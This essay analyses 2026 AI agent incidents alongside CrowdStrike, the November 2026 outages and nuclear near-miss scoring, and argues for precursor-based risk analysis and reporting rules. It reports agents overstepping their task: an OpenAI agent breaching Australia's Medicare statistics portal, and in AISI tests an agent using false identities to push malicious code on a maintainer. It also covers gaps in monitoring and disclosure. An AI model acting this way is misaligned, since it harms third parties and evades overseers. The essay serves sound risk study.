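On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released to parliament, says the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. On the Medicare portal, it read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

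Nobody noticed the breach until the agent had finished. OpenAI reviewed old runs and had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an inbox where the public can report security flaws, and staff read the message the next afternoon. They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September.

The government's own systems never detected the breach, and the prime minister wanted that failure investigated, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, an OpenAI executive agrees that the breach might never have been discovered without the company's email. The harm was small because the portal held statistics and did not run any medical service, so the incident is little evidence of how well Australia protects the systems that run those services.

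### Unsanctioned actions in British tests

*Incident Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a hacking test. In 10 of them, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they had not escaped. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

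In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but warns that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

On 28 July a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run within an hour.

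Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. Mythos 5 may be more prone to such behaviour, but the runs were not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured some of the tasks, which led agents to believe that the permitted route could not work. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because some agents went beyond their task even with correct instructions.

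### One faulty update in 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and could not restart normally. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many of the failed devices belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed surgeries. The risk analysis company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

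CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The company had sent the update to all its customers at once, and a fault in its checking software had let the error through. A trial on a small group of machines would probably have revealed the problem within minutes. CrowdStrike later began sending such updates in stages.

The times in the table run from the first intrusion, unsanctioned action or crash.

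| Incident | Time until somebody noticed | Further time until containment |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At most 2 days for Hugging Face; 8 days for OpenAI | Access cut by day 2; OpenAI stopped the test about a day after its alert |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days for OpenAI; 84 for the government | 4 days after the government read the email |
| British tests | Up to 3 days | Within an hour |
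| CrowdStrike | Minutes | Update withdrawn after 78 minutes; about 10 days to restore 99 percent of machines |

None of the three AI incidents was discovered through monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack, but it was not using them in the test. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious at once but took far longer to repair. An operator that measures only detection time would miss that delay.

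### The outages of November 2026

In November 2026, a series of failures hit critical sectors in the United States. *‘It’s not fine’* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) lists problems with Microsoft email, air traffic, banking at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency. Officials blamed faulty updates and configuration mistakes and said there had been no cyberattack.

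AI may have contributed indirectly to the outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some of them came from patches for flaws that AI had discovered. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a congressional official who said organisations were installing more patches at once than their systems could handle. If these accounts are correct, this is an early risk of the transition to AI. The evidence so far is mostly statements by officials, some of them anonymous, rather than technical investigations.

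Slow patching leaves an operator open to attack, but installing each patch also carries a small one-time risk. Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage. An operator that installs 100 patches a year has a 1 percent yearly chance of such an outage, and one that installs 1,000 has a 9.5 percent chance. Trying each patch on a few machines first would reduce this risk but cause a short delay.

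It is also unclear how unusual that month was. The head of a company that sells AI safeguards told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures were unlikely to be a coincidence. But thousands of large systems could fail in any week, and people notice clusters. In MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), Rob Karas of the American cybersecurity agency CISA says the number of outages had risen only "a little bit" compared with the previous 52 weeks. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a count gives a nationwide halt to flights the same weight as an ordinary outage, which does much less harm.

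### What an incident can prove

A single incident can show that something is possible. Before July 2026, a sceptic could doubt that hundreds of agents would cooperate to attack an outside company without being instructed to. The incidents also showed how particular defences behaved under pressure.

Incident reports do not show how often incidents happen, because that also requires knowing how many times they could have happened. OpenAI searched billions of old runs and has notified more than 100 organisations. If that meant 100 incidents in a billion runs, the rate would be one in 10 million. The rate in AISI's tests was one in 12, almost a million times as high. Neither rate applies to an AI agent at a power company, because many of OpenAI's runs may have had no way to reach the internet, while AISI deliberately removed safeguards and chose a difficult hacking task.

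Reporting is also uneven. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents left on a disused German website. OpenAI had not disclosed them when outside researchers published their findings. OpenAI says in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that there is no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. A company that searches its logs carefully and publishes the results will therefore appear more dangerous than one that does not search them.

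The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence too. Four years have passed without an AI catastrophe since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By the rule of three, this rules out only a constant rate above 0.75 catastrophes a year (3 divided by 4 years), at 95 percent confidence. That rate would mean a 53 percent chance of catastrophe every year. If the rate has doubled each year as AI improved, the rate in the fourth year could be as high as 1.6 and still be consistent with this record.

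Four years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence for choosing between lower rates. Suppose someone in 2022 thought that yearly rates of 1 percent and 10 percent were equally likely. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 96 percent at the lower rate and 67 percent at the higher one. After four such years, that person should raise the probability of the lower rate from 50 to 59 percent.

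### How the nuclear regulator counts near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faced the same difficulty, since reactor accidents are too rare to estimate the risk by counting them. Since 1979 its analysts have studied "precursors", events that could have led to damage to a reactor's core if more had gone wrong. They enter what failed into the plant's risk model and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event is a precursor if that chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. In 2002, for example, inspectors found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

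Adding up these chances gives the expected number of accidents from such events. At the hypothetical plant in the engineering models, storms cut the grid connection 0.03 times a year, so a hundred plants like it would have about 30 such disconnections in ten years.

Suppose all 30 storms ended safely, but a generator was out for repair during one of them. Each of the other 29 storms had a 0.00004 chance of damaging the core, the chance that both generators and the staff would fail (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1). The storm with one generator had a 0.002 chance (0.02 × 0.1). The total is 0.00316 over 1,000 plant-years, or about one accident in 316,000 plant-years. On the same record, the rule of three would exclude only a rate above one in 333. The storm with one generator accounted for 63 percent of the danger, so the plants should pay more attention to when they schedule repairs.

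The extra precision comes from the risk model, and the estimate is too low if that model leaves out causes that can disable both generators at once, such as bad fuel. Analysts also count the same danger twice if they score the storms and then score every test in which both generators fail, because the second score already includes the chance that a storm arrives while the generators are out of order.

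### Scoring the malicious code

Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER that infrastructure operators should treat the recent agent incidents as near misses. The suggestion is reasonable, although his company has an interest in selling security to those operators. AISI's most serious case is a good one to analyze this way because the further steps needed for the code to disrupt a critical operation are clear. The chances in the table are invented.

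| Next step toward an accident | Chance | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer accepts the code | 1 in 10 | How often maintainers accept harmful code from convincing strangers |
| A critical operator installs it before anyone removes it | 1 in 20 | Which operators use the software, and how soon they update it |
| The code disrupts the operation | 1 in 50 | What the code would do on the operator's systems |
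| The fallback fails | 1 in 10 | Results of drills with the system switched off |

Multiplying these gives a chance of one in 100,000. If each figure could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be off by a factor of about nine, or 81 if the errors all run in the same direction. An agent that convinced the maintainer half the time would raise the chance to one in 20,000.

To turn this score into a yearly rate, analysts would also need to know how many similar runs take place each year. AISI saw one attempt of this kind in 122 runs. At that rate, 100,000 such runs a year worldwide would produce about 820 attempts and 0.008 expected disruptions. If most agents run with better safeguards, there would be fewer attempts, but nobody has published a count.

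Experiments could supply some of the missing data. Consenting maintainers could review a mix of harmless and flawed code without knowing which was which, and operators could practise working without a given program. It would be harder to predict what a different agent would do. AISI cannot yet say whether its agent understood that it was dealing with real people. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to record which safeguards were active and whether the agent would have gone further under other conditions.

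A nuclear plant also changes slowly, so last year's precursors help analysts estimate next year's risk. AISI has since restricted internet access in its tests and is adding live monitoring, which should make the same event less likely, but newer models may make other events more likely. Analysts would therefore have to recalculate the score for each new model and set of safeguards. Like event trees, the method misses slow harms such as the gradual loss of human influence.

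### What companies have to report

American nuclear plants must report many safety failures within 60 days, even if nobody was hurt. Most AI reporting rules depend on whether harm occurred. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California requires developers of the most advanced AI to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. AISI's malicious code harmed nobody, so it would probably fall outside both definitions.

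According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the Australian government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. At present, companies decide whether to notify anyone. The official recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), is only that the government should "consider" mandatory reports with a time limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents.

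A duty to report incidents does not guarantee prompt reports. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of the agency that runs Medicare, which has to report serious data breaches to a regulator. In 117 of 165 cases, the agency reported the breach 50 or more days after learning of it.

A precursor analysis would need more than prompt reports of misaligned behaviour. The developer knows how many runs took place and which safeguards were on, and a law could require it to report both. But only the operators know which software their equipment depends on and how long their staff could manage without it. The nuclear regulator can combine each event report with a risk model of the plant where it happened, but an AI regulator would first have to get operators to build such models.
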